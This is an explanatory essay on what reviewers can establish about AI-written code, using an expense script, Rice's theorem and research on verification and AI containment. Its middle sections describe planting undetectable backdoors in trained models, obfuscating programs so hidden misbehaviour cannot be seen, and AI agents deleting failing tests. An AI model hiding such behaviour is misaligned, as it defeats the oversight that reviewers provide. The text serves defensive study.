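# Reviewing AI-Generated Code: What a Reviewer Can and Cannot Establish About What a Program Could Do

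## What code review is and what is asked of it when an AI writes the program

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of the code that people run. The author edits a private copy of the program and submits the change with a short description. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, calls this submission a *pull request*. The reviewer sees a *diff*, which shows the lines that the change would add and remove, and writes comments beside them. The author responds with a new version, and this may repeat several times before the reviewer approves or rejects the change. Google requires a review for almost every change, and an author there cannot add such a change to the company's code until a reviewer marks it LGTM ("looks good to me").

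An LGTM at Google means that another engineer believes the code does what its author claims and finds it understandable. In a second approval, an owner of that part of the code agrees that the change belongs there. In a third, someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that the change follows the language's conventions. One person gives all three approvals in most reviews.

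Google's engineers value code review more for keeping code understandable to colleagues in later years than for finding defects, because people read a piece of code far more often than they write it. Review also keeps the style consistent, spreads knowledge between author and reviewer, and leaves a record for later engineers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mix of purposes across the field, where review catches defects, trains newcomers, keeps a team aware of what its members are doing, and serves as a form of governance.

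The standard for approval is modest. Google asks its reviewers to approve a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the system, even if it is not perfect (quoted in Willison, 2019). That is a good rule for colleagues who will keep fixing the same system for years, but nobody designed it to certify that a program cannot do harm.

### When the author is an AI system

AI systems now write a large share of new code, though estimates vary with who is counting and what they count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, counting lines that reached production. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value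 exceeds monthly employee costs*. The prospectus does not define "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, and Anthropic acknowledges there that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The two figures should not be read as a ten-point rise, because Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more before June, with scripts and experimental code included.

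Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, and Google adds that human developers review what the AI generates. Both companies sell coding tools and are reporting on themselves. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) noted in October. Fortune (2026) reported in January on an independent but now rather old measurement, a study in the journal *Science* that put the AI-written share of Python functions on GitHub at about 29% in the United States.

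The newest numbers are GitHub's own. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little step-by-step direction, opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026, as Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports. That was over 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. (A share of pull requests is not a share of code, since one may alter a single line and another ten thousand.)

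Code review is by definition done by someone other than the author, but when a developer instructs an agent and then reads the code it returns, it is not obvious whether the developer is the author or the reviewer. In public GitHub data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine the change in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests; the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. A less ambiguous measure, the share of merged agent-written changes that no human reviewed at all, fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human authors.

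The reviewer is often a machine too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In that survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI review paid for the survey, so its results call for some caution, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also found the shortage of reviewers' time that the survey describes, using data from 718 firms.

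A reviewer has less to rely on besides the code itself when the author is an AI system rather than a colleague. A colleague can explain what a line is for, will probably have to maintain it, and has a reputation to protect. An AI system can produce an explanation on request, but that explanation is more generated text, which someone also has to check.

AI-written code also differs from human-written code. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and had three families of AI models write their own versions from the same descriptions. They then ran automated checkers on all 787,562 pairs. The AI versions had roughly half the lines and half the branching. In Python and Java, the checkers gave the AI versions more security warnings than the human versions, and more severe ones, while in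 C the human versions got more of the high-severity memory warnings. Improta and colleagues worry that reviewers' habits, which developed around human mistakes, lead them to look in the wrong places in AI-written code. The worry is reasonable, but the study compared code and did not test reviewers.

Current advice for reviewers adapts the old routine. GitHub recommends running the tests and automated checkers first, then asking whether the code solves the right problem, then checking that any outside packages it depends on exist. It also warns reviewers to look for tests that the AI deleted or skipped instead of fixing, and to distrust code that merely "looks right". This advice is sensible, but much of it concerns cases that somebody thought to try, and the untried cases are the ones that matter when the review is the last check before the code runs.

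### A program to review

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks a coding assistant for a script that totals each employee's expense claims for the month and writes the totals to one report. The claims are in one folder as CSV files, which are plain-text tables. The assistant returns the program below, with a note that the totals were correct for a sample folder.

```python
"""Total the expense claims in one folder and write one report."""
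import csv
import sys
from decimal import Decimal
from pathlib import Path

REPORT_NAME = "report.csv"


def read_claims(path):
    """Yield (employee, amount) for every claim in one file."""
    with path.open(newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            yield row["employee"].strip(), Decimal(row["amount"])


def total_claims(folder):
    """Add up the claims in every CSV file in the folder."""
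    totals = {}
    for path in sorted(folder.glob("*.csv")):
        for employee, amount in read_claims(path):
            totals[employee] = totals.get(employee, Decimal(0)) + amount
    return totals


def write_report(folder, totals):
    """Write one line per employee, in alphabetical order."""
    with (folder / REPORT_NAME).open("w", newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        out = csv.writer(f)
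        out.writerow(["employee", "amount"])
        for employee, amount in sorted(totals.items()):
            out.writerow([employee, f"{amount:.2f}"])


def main():
    if len(sys.argv) != 2:
        sys.exit("usage: expenses.py FOLDER")
    folder = Path(sys.argv[1])
    write_report(folder, total_claims(folder))


if __name__ == "__main__":
    main()
```

The program takes a folder, opens every file in it whose name ends in `.csv`, and adds the amount in each row to that employee's total. It then writes the totals to `report.csv` in the same folder. `Decimal` is Python's type for decimal arithmetic, which avoids the small errors that arise when cents are stored as ordinary floating-point numbers.

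The clerk's employer would like answers to four questions before anyone runs this on real claims:

1. Can it send data off the machine?
2. Can it change any file but the report?
3. Does it always finish?
4. Is every total right on every input?

### What it did, what it would do, what it could do

The assistant's note covers what the program did on the inputs tried. If the sample folder held two claims by an employee named Ana, for 20.00 and 15.50, and the report listed her total as 35.50, that is good evidence about one run on one folder.

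Questions 3 and 4 concern what the program would do on every input, and here the sample is misleading. When the program runs again on the same folder, the folder also contains `report.csv` from the first run. That file's name ends in `.csv` and its columns are headed `employee` and `amount`, just like a file of claims, so the program reads its own report as more claims. Ana's total becomes 71.00 on the second run and 106.50 on the third, yet every test that starts from a fresh folder will pass.

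This is a *hidden behaviour*, meaning something a program would do on some input or in some state that neither its description nor its tests reveal. The term covers planted behaviour as well as behaviour that, as here, nobody noticed. The repeated run is a *witness*, a concrete input or run that shows the behaviour exists and that anyone can check. One bad run is enough to answer no to question 4, but a thousand good runs would not have been enough to answer yes, because the number of possible folders is unlimited.

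Making the program skip its own report is easy, but the employer then has to ask question 4 again about the repaired version, and answering it requires a more exact definition of "right". The employer must decide, for example, whether "Ana Ruiz" and "ana ruiz" are one employee or two, and whether a negative amount is a refund or a typing error. A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do that is precise enough to check the program against. "Total the claims per employee" is too loose to be one because it leaves these questions open.

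Questions 1 and 2 bring in what the program could do with the power it has. The listing contains no networking code, and a reader may well conclude that it never opens a connection. The clerk's computer would allow one all the same. A program's *authority* is everything it could cause to happen in the world, directly or through other code it can call, and the expense program can call anything in Python's standard library, which includes tools for sending data over a network. Most of this is *ambient authority*, power that code has merely by running, without anyone having handed it over: if the clerk may open the payroll file, so may any script the clerk starts. The alternative is to hand a program *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable reference to a resource that both names it and permits its use, such as an open handle on the claims folder, given to a program that has no means of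 opening anything else by name. (The word has nothing to do here with how skilled an AI system is.)

The difference between "would" and "could" matters because a conclusion about what this code would do has to be checked again whenever somebody edits the code or updates a library it uses. A limit on what the program could do may hold through those changes. If the machine gives the program no network access, for example, the answer to question 1 is the same whatever the code contains. The report will still leave the machine if the clerk keeps the folder in a directory that another program copies to a cloud service, but question 1 covers only the expense program and the code it calls. The copying belongs in a separate review.

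### One program says little about its model

Reviewing one program gives far too little evidence to judge the AI system that wrote it. Suppose a model puts a serious hidden behaviour into one program in a hundred. A reviewer who examines a single program, and never misses anything, will find it clean 99 times out of 100. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad program, the reviewer would need to examine 299, assuming the faults occur independently.

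Improta and colleagues give a sense of the scale required: they report differences between models and between languages as rates over hundreds of thousands of functions. They also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had selected for being prone to problems. Automated checkers reported defects on roughly two thirds of the tasks and security problems on roughly one third, and only a minority of tasks were fully clean. Someone who reviewed only one of the clean tasks would have formed a good opinion of the model without any grounds for it.

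A reviewer can't learn much more about the author from a bad program. A careless model, a usually careful one, or a person could have written the same code that doubles Ana's expenses. A reviewer also can't conclude from the model's good record that this program is correct, because it may be the one in a hundred that is wrong.

### Terms for the checking itself

All four questions ask about *semantic properties*, facts about what a program does as opposed to how its text is written. "The word `socket` does not appear" is a fact about the text; "the program never opens a network connection" is a semantic property. Anyone who tries to establish such properties, by hand or with a tool, will need a few more words:

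- A *sound analysis* never passes a program that breaks the rule, though it may reject programs that keep it. A checker that rejects every program is sound, and useless.
- A *false alarm* is a warning about a program that does nothing wrong, such as a warning that the expense program writes to the disk, when writing the report is its job.
- A *language subset* is a programming language with some features forbidden, so that a checker or reader can assume more. Python without the power to load code while running would be one.
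- A *total language* is a language in which every program finishes on every input. It offers no way to write a loop that runs forever.
- The *trusted base* is the set of parts that must be right for a guarantee to hold. For any claim about the expense program it includes the Python interpreter, the `csv` module and the operating system, none of which appears in the diff.

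## Which questions about a program can be answered from its text

The employer's four questions all concern what the expense program does, but answering them requires different evidence. "Is it safe?" is harder to work with than any of the four because it combines several kinds of claim, which a reviewer has to separate before looking for evidence.

### Kinds of claim

The easiest claim to settle is that a behaviour exists, for instance that some folder makes the program produce a wrong total. One example is enough to prove it, such as the folder that still holds an earlier report.

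One input that triggers a behaviour refutes the claim that it *never* occurs, but confirming that claim takes an argument that covers every input. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) likewise says that debugging and safety evaluations of AI systems can prove that problems are present but not that they are absent.

Logicians call these claims Π₁ ("pi-one") and Σ₁ ("sigma-one"), the labels used in the title of *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026). A Π₁ claim is that every one of an endless series of checkable cases comes out right, while a Σ₁ claim is that at least one such case exists. The claim that a program is safe is Π₁. A proof of its safety is a finite text that someone can find and check, so it is a kind of witness that the program never does anything unsafe. The claim that such a proof exists is therefore Σ₁.

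The question "Does it always finish?" fits neither pattern. A run that ends proves that the program finishes on that input, but a run still going after an hour proves nothing, since it might end in the next minute. To show that the program can fail to finish, a reviewer needs an input and an argument that the run on that input never ends. One such argument is that the program has returned to an exact earlier state with nothing new to read, so it must repeat the same steps forever.

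A claim that a program cannot reach a resource is a claim about the program's authority, so a single route to the resource refutes it, even if the program never takes that route. For question 1, the expense program's access to the standard library is such a route.

Whether a program keeps a secret depends on how pairs of its runs compare. Suppose the employer wants Ana's line in the report to reveal nothing about Ben's claims. Nobody can catch a violation by looking at one report, because a line that reads 35.50 could have been produced with or without using Ben's claims. The violation appears only when someone runs the program on two folders that differ in Ben's claims alone, and Ana's line comes out different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) introduced the name *hyperproperty* for such requirements. An ordinary property sorts single runs into allowed and forbidden ones,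 and a program satisfies it if all its runs are allowed. A hyperproperty sorts whole sets of runs, so it can express how one run must relate to another.

The expense program breaks this requirement. Ana's line appears as usual if Ben's amount is `12.00`, but if somebody typed `twelve` instead, `Decimal` can't convert it, the program stops with an error, and Ana has no line. The leak is trivial here, but it might not be in a program that handled medical records.

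Whenever a developer asks an AI system to tidy a program without changing what it does, the reviewer has to ask whether the two versions are equivalent. A single input on which they differ shows that they are not. A repair, by contrast, should change the program's behavior, but only where it was wrong. The repaired expense program should do the same as the old one on every fresh folder and something different when the folder already contains an old report.

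| Claim | What confirms it | What refutes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A behaviour exists | One witness | An argument covering every input | "Some folder gives a wrong total" |
| A behaviour never occurs | An argument covering every input | One witness | Question 4 |
| The program always finishes | An argument covering every input | An input, with an argument that its run never ends | Question 3 |
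| A resource is out of reach | A limit that the machine or the language enforces | One route to the resource, used or not | Questions 1 and 2 |
| A secret does not affect an output | An argument covering every pair of runs that differ only in the secret | Two such runs with different outputs | "Ana's line reveals nothing about Ben's claims" |
| Two versions are equivalent | An argument covering every input | One input on which they differ | "The tidied script does what the old one did" |

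Questions 1 and 2 are about reach because the employer asked what the program *can* do. If the employer only wants to know whether this code, as written, ever changes another file, question 2 becomes a claim that a behaviour never occurs, and a linked file is a witness against it. On most systems a file name can be a link to a different file. If `report.csv` is a link to a payroll file with the same two column headings, the program will overwrite the payroll file. Whether that counts as changing a file "but the report" depends on whether "the report" means a name or a file, which only the employer can decide.

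### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no tool can give a correct yes or no to any one of these questions for every program. His proof covers all yes-or-no questions about what programs do, except those that have the same answer for every program.

A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that do the same thing either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is *undecidable*, meaning that no method, given the text of any program, can always finish and correctly determine whether the program has the property.

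The proof rests on an older result about the *halting problem*, the problem of telling from a program and an input whether the run will ever end. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method solves it for all programs. If a checker always answered correctly, anyone could write a contrary program that takes a program's text, uses the checker to test whether that program finishes when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When the contrary program runs on its own text, it loops forever if the checker predicts that it will finish, and it stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program.

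The step from there to Rice's theorem can be shown with a property close to question 1, "never sends anything over a network". The proof uses a small wrapper around an arbitrary program T and an input I.

```python
def wrapper():
    run_sealed_off(T, I)   # T can touch nothing outside itself
    send("hello")          # the run gets here only if T finishes
```

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that takes any program's text and always reports correctly whether the program ever sends anything.
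2. Pick any T and any I. Nobody needs to know whether T finishes on I.
3. Write the wrapper. This takes a moment, and nobody has to run it.
4. If T finishes, the wrapper sends "hello". If T runs forever, the wrapper never reaches its second line and sends nothing.
5. Give the wrapper's text to the checker. The answer "it sends" means that T finishes, and "it never sends" means that T runs forever.
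6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I, which could have been any program and any input. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so the checker does not exist.

The same wrapper works for every other property that Rice's theorem covers. If a program that loops forever and does nothing else has the property, we choose a program B that lacks it and make the wrapper behave like B once T has finished. The wrapper then lacks the property if T finishes and has it if T runs forever. If the looping program lacks the property, we choose a B that has it, and the wrapper has the property exactly when T finishes.

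Rice stated his theorem for the function a program computes from inputs to outputs, which does not strictly include effects such as sending a message or deleting a file. This makes little difference to a reviewer, because the wrapper argument works for any effect an observer could notice. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a refinement of Rice's theorem to observable behaviour that includes such effects.

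### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a method that is right about all programs. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that this does not rule out a correct verdict on a particular program, which is what a reviewer needs. For example, no tool can answer Question 3, whether a program finishes, for every program, but a reviewer can answer it for the expense program in a few sentences. The program has three loops, over the files in a folder, the rows in a file and the employees in the totals. Each goes through a finite list, so the program finishes, provided the files are finite and nobody keeps adding rows while it reads them.

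The theorem also does not cover questions about the text itself, and a simple tool can answer them without error. The tool can also determine what a program does in its first million steps on one given input by running them.

Some questions about a single program are still very hard to answer. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A ten-line program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and send a message if it found an exception. A beginner could understand every line, but nobody knows whether the program would ever send the message, because nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

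A reviewer who looks for a proof of safety may also fail to find one. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that, in any fixed system of axioms, some safe programs have no proof of their safety, and that there is no rule for when to stop searching. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, illustrated the difficulty with about 40 abstract machines, each with five internal states, that were believed to run forever, though nobody had been able to prove it. Hard cases can sometimes be settled, however. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of these machines with a computer-checked proof.

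### Finite programs are hard too

Rice's theorem depends on unlimited memory or unlimited inputs, and real computers have neither. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so in principle someone could check every case. In practice, even small inputs have too many possible values to test. A single 64-bit input, the size of eight characters of text, has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. At that rate, trying every possible text as long as the nine-character row `Ana,20.00` would take about 150,000 years.

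Random testing does no better at finding a rare trigger. If a program misbehaves on exactly one 64-bit value, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting it.

A clever search could skip most of the inputs, but it would probably still be too slow for some programs. Suppose there are a few hundred on-off switches and a long list of rules such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 12 is on". Deciding whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule is called the *satisfiability problem*. A program could read a setting, check the rules one by one, and delete a file if they all hold. Anyone who found an input that triggers the deletion would have solved the problem. Satisfiability is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that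 no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

The program in that argument doesn't need a loop whose length depends on the input. Allowing open-ended loops in limited memory makes checking harder. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that checking one fixed finite system is decidable but *PSPACE-hard*, which is at least as hard as NP-hard and probably harder.

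These hardness results describe worst cases. The rules in an office script seldom encode a hard puzzle, and automated solvers handle many large satisfiability problems that come from real programs. The results give a reviewer no reason to expect trouble from the expense program, but they do mean that we can't dismiss Rice's theorem by arguing that the computer is finite and we could therefore check everything.

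### When the text is written to reveal nothing

So far we have assumed that a program's text shows how it works. *Obfuscating* a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but its text reveals as little as possible. Cryptographers have studied how far this can go, mainly to protect secrets inside software, and their results show limits on what any reader can recover.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proves that no method can rewrite every program so that its text reveals no more than running it would. For some programs, every possible version of the text reveals a fact that nobody could feasibly learn by running them. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, but the proof uses specially constructed programs and doesn't show that the same is true of any ordinary one.

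The same paper proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs have the same size and do the same thing on every input, nobody should be able to feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated program was made from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) showed that this is possible if certain widely accepted cryptographic assumptions hold. *On Extractability Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2014) had already shown that the guarantee also covers programs that differ on a few inputs, as long as nobody can feasibly find those inputs. A clean program and one that misbehaves on a few such inputs can therefore have texts that no human or AI reviewer, however experienced or capable, could feasibly tell apart.

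Known methods of this kind are far too slow for everyday software, so a reviewer is unlikely to encounter one. The results matter because they show that more effort will not always reveal what a program does from its text. A reviewer who can't follow a program has learned nothing about whether it is harmless, and can reasonably send it back for that reason alone.

The same problem arises with learned components, which reviewers do encounter. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a dishonest party who trains a classifier for a client. They proved, again under cryptographic assumptions, that this party can plant a hidden behaviour in the model that no feasible testing will find. For some simple kinds of model, the client could not find it even by inspecting the model's full internals and training data. This second proof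 covers particular training methods and not the large networks now in common use, so it does not establish that every model could contain behaviour that no inspection would find. It does show that access to all of a model's parameters does not guarantee that a reviewer will find such behaviour.

Suppose the next version of the expense program includes a small trained model that labels each claim "travel" or "meals". The script around it may be twenty clear lines, but the model is a file of numbers that no reviewer can verify by reading. The reviewer can still check what the program does with the label. If the label only chooses a column in the report, and loading the file runs no code, then the worst the model can do is put a claim in the wrong column.

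### From undecidable programs to uncontainable AI

Several authors have drawn much larger conclusions from the wrapper argument. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R harms people when it runs on data D. Their wrapper runs an arbitrary program and then a harmful routine, which it reaches only if the program halts. Computing Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no program can do it.

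To connect the wrapper to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, that its input may contain any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. They consider avoiding the result by building the machine from a restricted class of programs that people can verify, but reject this, arguing that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change are too complex for such restrictions.

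The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem to the familiar fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. People can still prove particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers want to know about particular programs, and they can write those programs to be easier to verify. They could do this for an AI system too, since its designers need not let it run arbitrary subroutines.

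The reply is right about the logic, and even a machine that does run arbitrary programs may be easy to judge on some points. An interpreter that offers no network function can run any program, but none of them will open a connection. The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues therefore depends more on the assumption that a harmful operation is always within the machine's reach than on the assumption that the machine can simulate everything. The first assumption is often false for a script with a short list of effects. It is much more plausible for a system that talks to millions of people and acts on their behalf, because almost any message could harm someone, and no one can remove "harm" from the language the way one removes a network function. CSER grants that complex programs may have unintended consequences that are hard to foresee in practice, a difficulty that does not depend on Rice's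 theorem.

Fox has a more technical objection. Rice's theorem applies to properties that depend only on what a program does, and Fox argues that intelligence probably depends on speed as well, since a machine that needed a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent. If so, Rice's theorem alone does not prove that it is undecidable whether a machine is intelligent. The objection seems sound for intelligence, but it doesn't help a reviewer much, because whether a program sends payroll data to a stranger doesn't depend on how fast it runs.

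Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, define an AI system as aligned if a judge function approves its output for every input. They accept that no method can decide this for an arbitrary system, so they recommend building systems from parts already proved sound and making sure that every system halts. In their view, guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable, though not necessarily tractable.

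Even for programs that always halt, no general method can decide from the text whether a program could ever print a forbidden word. Take any program T and input I, and write a second program that reads a number n, runs T on I for n steps, prints the forbidden word if T has finished by then, and stops. The second program always halts, but it prints the word for some n exactly when T halts on I. Anyone who could decide whether it ever prints the word could therefore solve the halting problem. In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2018) works out exactly which properties are decidable in languages where every program halts, and "never prints the forbidden word" is not one of them.

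Halting does suffice when the input size is also limited. Melo and colleagues discuss such a case, neural networks with L-bit inputs, where someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs. At a billion checks a second, this is the same exhaustive test that would take one machine 585 years for L = 64. They suggest 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit on the number of states, but checking that many at the same rate would take one machine 38 million years and a million machines 38 years. Their more practical proposal is to run the judge on each output as it appears and substitute a harmless output whenever the judge disapproves, so that nothing has to be decided in advance. This works only if someone can write the judge, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty, and only if nothing harmful happens before the judge has seen the output.

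Gumbau Mezquita gives a pessimistic reply to Melo and colleagues. Checking one finite configuration is possible in principle, but certifying a system across all finite configurations is again undecidable, and no algorithm can tell in general whether a certificate will still hold after the system has modified itself. No verifier of general systems can therefore be infallible, complete and tractable all at once. The mathematics is standard, but how much it matters depends on what the reviewer has to cover. A reviewer approving a fixed script needs a verdict on one configuration, which Gumbau Mezquita accepts is possible in principle, and can ask for a new review when the script changes. The reviewer can't rely on a later review if the system rewrites itself and runs the result unreviewed.

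### Rejecting what is not evidently safe

Containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, means letting every harmless program run, but a reviewer does not have to approve every harmless program. A reviewer can approve only programs with a clear argument in their favour and reject the rest. That reviewer would reject hard cases such as the contrary program, the wrapper and the Goldbach program without having to decide whether they are harmless.

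*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states this precisely, although its conclusion is pessimistic. A guardrail, a machine that decides whether a program may run, is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous programs. No algorithm is both sound and complete for a non-trivial set of behaviours. The reviewer in the last paragraph gives up completeness and keeps soundness, which no theorem forbids. *Pandora's Toolbox* also proves that no finite blacklist of programs is sound, because infinitely many programs produce each dangerous behaviour.

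A sound checker for a property covered by Rice's theorem must reject infinitely many good programs. Suppose it wrongly rejected only a thousand. Someone could list those thousand as exceptions, and the checker with its list would be right about every program, which the theorem rules out. The same reasoning applies to any finite number.

Adding rules to a rulebook can certify more safe programs, but never all of them. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* shows that a rulebook of n bits cannot certify all the compliant plans of n bits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) likewise proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity.

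The same limit applies to a more intelligent checker. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers an AI system that verifies programs, may decline to answer, and never makes a false claim. If people are also entitled to trust that it never makes one, then it can't match human reasoning on this task, because it will have to decline to answer for some programs where a person can work out the answer.

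Counting the program texts a rule rejects overstates the burden, because the employer only needs some program that totals expenses, and there are infinitely many. Suppose the reviewer's rule for question 2 is that no line may open a file for writing unless the code spells out the full file name. The expense program breaks this rule because whoever runs it chooses the folder. The assistant can rewrite the program in a minute so that it prints the report, and the clerk can direct the output to a file in the command that runs it. Rejecting a program therefore creates less work than it did when a colleague had to spend an afternoon on each rewrite.

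A rewrite of this kind is always possible in principle when the claim is that a program never does some forbidden thing. The rewrite puts the program behind a guard that stops it the moment it attempts the forbidden action. The guarded version never performs that action, and if the original never attempted it either, the two behave identically. Questions 1 and 2 concern claims of this type. The method fails for question 3 because a guard that stops the program after an hour would also stop a good program that needed two. For question 4, the guard would already need the right totals.

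The number of needless rejections also matters in practice. If ten of 1,000 programs are bad, a sound checker that also rejects one good program in five will reject 208 programs, 198 of them good. A team that finds that nineteen in twenty rejections were needless will be tempted to start overruling the checker. Once it does so on instinct, it can let bad programs through, and its review process is no longer sound.

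Rejection is also not always the safe choice. If the program fixes a security hole in software that is already running, the hole stays open while the program is sent back for revision. The reviewer then has to compare the risk of approving the new program with the risk of continuing to run the old one, since both are "not evidently safe".

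## What human reviewers find and miss

A reviewer who rejects every program that isn't evidently safe still needs someone to judge which ones are, and for most programs that is a person reading the code. People are good at parts of this job. They know what the program is for, they know that a refund is recorded as a negative claim, and they can notice that a line is odd even when it breaks no rule. But readers get no signal when they overlook a problem, so the best way to learn how much they miss is to give them programs with known faults and count the faults they miss.

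### Reading without trusting the author

In ordinary review the reader leans on the author. The reader learns from the description what to expect and from the names what each part does, and slows down only where something looks unusual. With an untrusted author, the description, the comments and the names are all claims to check. A careful reader can then work in five steps:

1. Fix the questions before opening the code.
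2. List every outside effect, meaning each place where the program touches anything beyond its own memory.
3. Trace backwards from each effect to everything that can influence it.
4. Account for every branch, including the ones the program takes when something fails.
5. Refuse whatever remains unexplained.

For the expense program, the employer has supplied four questions. The reviewer should still define any vague words, for example by deciding that "the report" means the file named `report.csv` in the folder the clerk chooses. It helps to write this down before reading the code, because a reviewer who starts with the code tends to ask whether it does what it appears to do, and the answer is nearly always yes.

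The list of effects is short:

| Effect | Where | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code from four standard modules | The import lines | The Python installation |
| Reads the command line | `main` | Whoever starts the program |
| Lists a folder | `total_claims` | The folder named on the command line |
| Reads files | `read_claims` | Every name in that folder that ends in `.csv` |
| Creates or empties a file | `write_report` | That folder and the fixed name `report.csv` |
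| Writes rows | `write_report` | Names and amounts from the files it read |
| Prints a message and stops | `main`, or any step that fails | The usage text, or Python's own error report |

No line opens a network connection, but that does not settle question 1. Tracing backwards from the write shows that the file name is a constant that no line changes, but the folder comes straight from the command line. If the clerk types the path of a shared network drive, the operating system will send the report to another machine.

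Tracing the contents also shows that employees' names pass from the claims to the report with only the surrounding spaces removed. Many spreadsheet programs treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. Anyone who can submit a claim may therefore be able to put a formula into the file that the accounts department opens, even though each line of code involved is ordinary.

The program has only two `if` statements, and neither needs much attention. Most of its branches are unwritten, because any loop may run zero times and almost any operation on a file can fail. Some of what a reader finds by going through them:

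- On Linux the pattern `*.csv` does not match `MARCH.CSV`, so the program skips that file without a message and the totals come out too low. On Windows it reads the file.
- `Decimal` accepts the text `NaN`, short for "not a number". One such entry turns the employee's total into `NaN`, and no error appears.
- If an amount reads `twelve`, the program stops before it opens the report for writing. Last month's report stays in the folder, and a clerk who misses the error message may send it on.
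- If an entry in the folder is a named pipe, a channel through which one program feeds data to another, the program waits until something opens the other end. The earlier argument that it always finishes therefore holds only for ordinary files.

The last step is to refuse lines that can't be explained. A reader can explain every line of this listing, although explaining `*.csv` properly means noticing that the program will read its own old report. But suppose the listing also had a line that skipped any file over ten megabytes. The line might be a sensible precaution or a leftover from another program the model had seen, but the employer never asked for it and it changes the totals. The reviewer doesn't have to work out which it is. The line should be removed unless the employer agrees to it and adds it to the specification.

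### The Pvote review

In 2007 a group of reviewers tried this kind of reading on a real program, under about the best conditions anyone could arrange. The program, Pvote, presents a ballot on a voting machine and records the voter's choices. Its author, Ka-Ping Yee, in *Extending prerendered-interface voting software to support accessibility and other ballot features*, described insiders who plant bugs on purpose as among the most serious and most poorly addressed threats to voting systems. He wrote Pvote so that reviewers would not need to trust its developers' honesty or competence.

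He did this mainly by keeping the program small. Pvote had 460 lines of code, while the Diebold AccuVote TS, a commercial voting machine of the time, ran on more than 31,000. Yee moved most of the complexity into a separate file, prepared in advance, that contains the screens and sounds of a particular ballot. Anyone can inspect this file and try it out on an ordinary computer. He generally chose the design that made the program smaller or simpler. For example, he left the images uncompressed because compression would have given reviewers more code to read. He also wrote the program in Pthin, a subset of Python defined for the review, so the reviewers had less of the language to consider.

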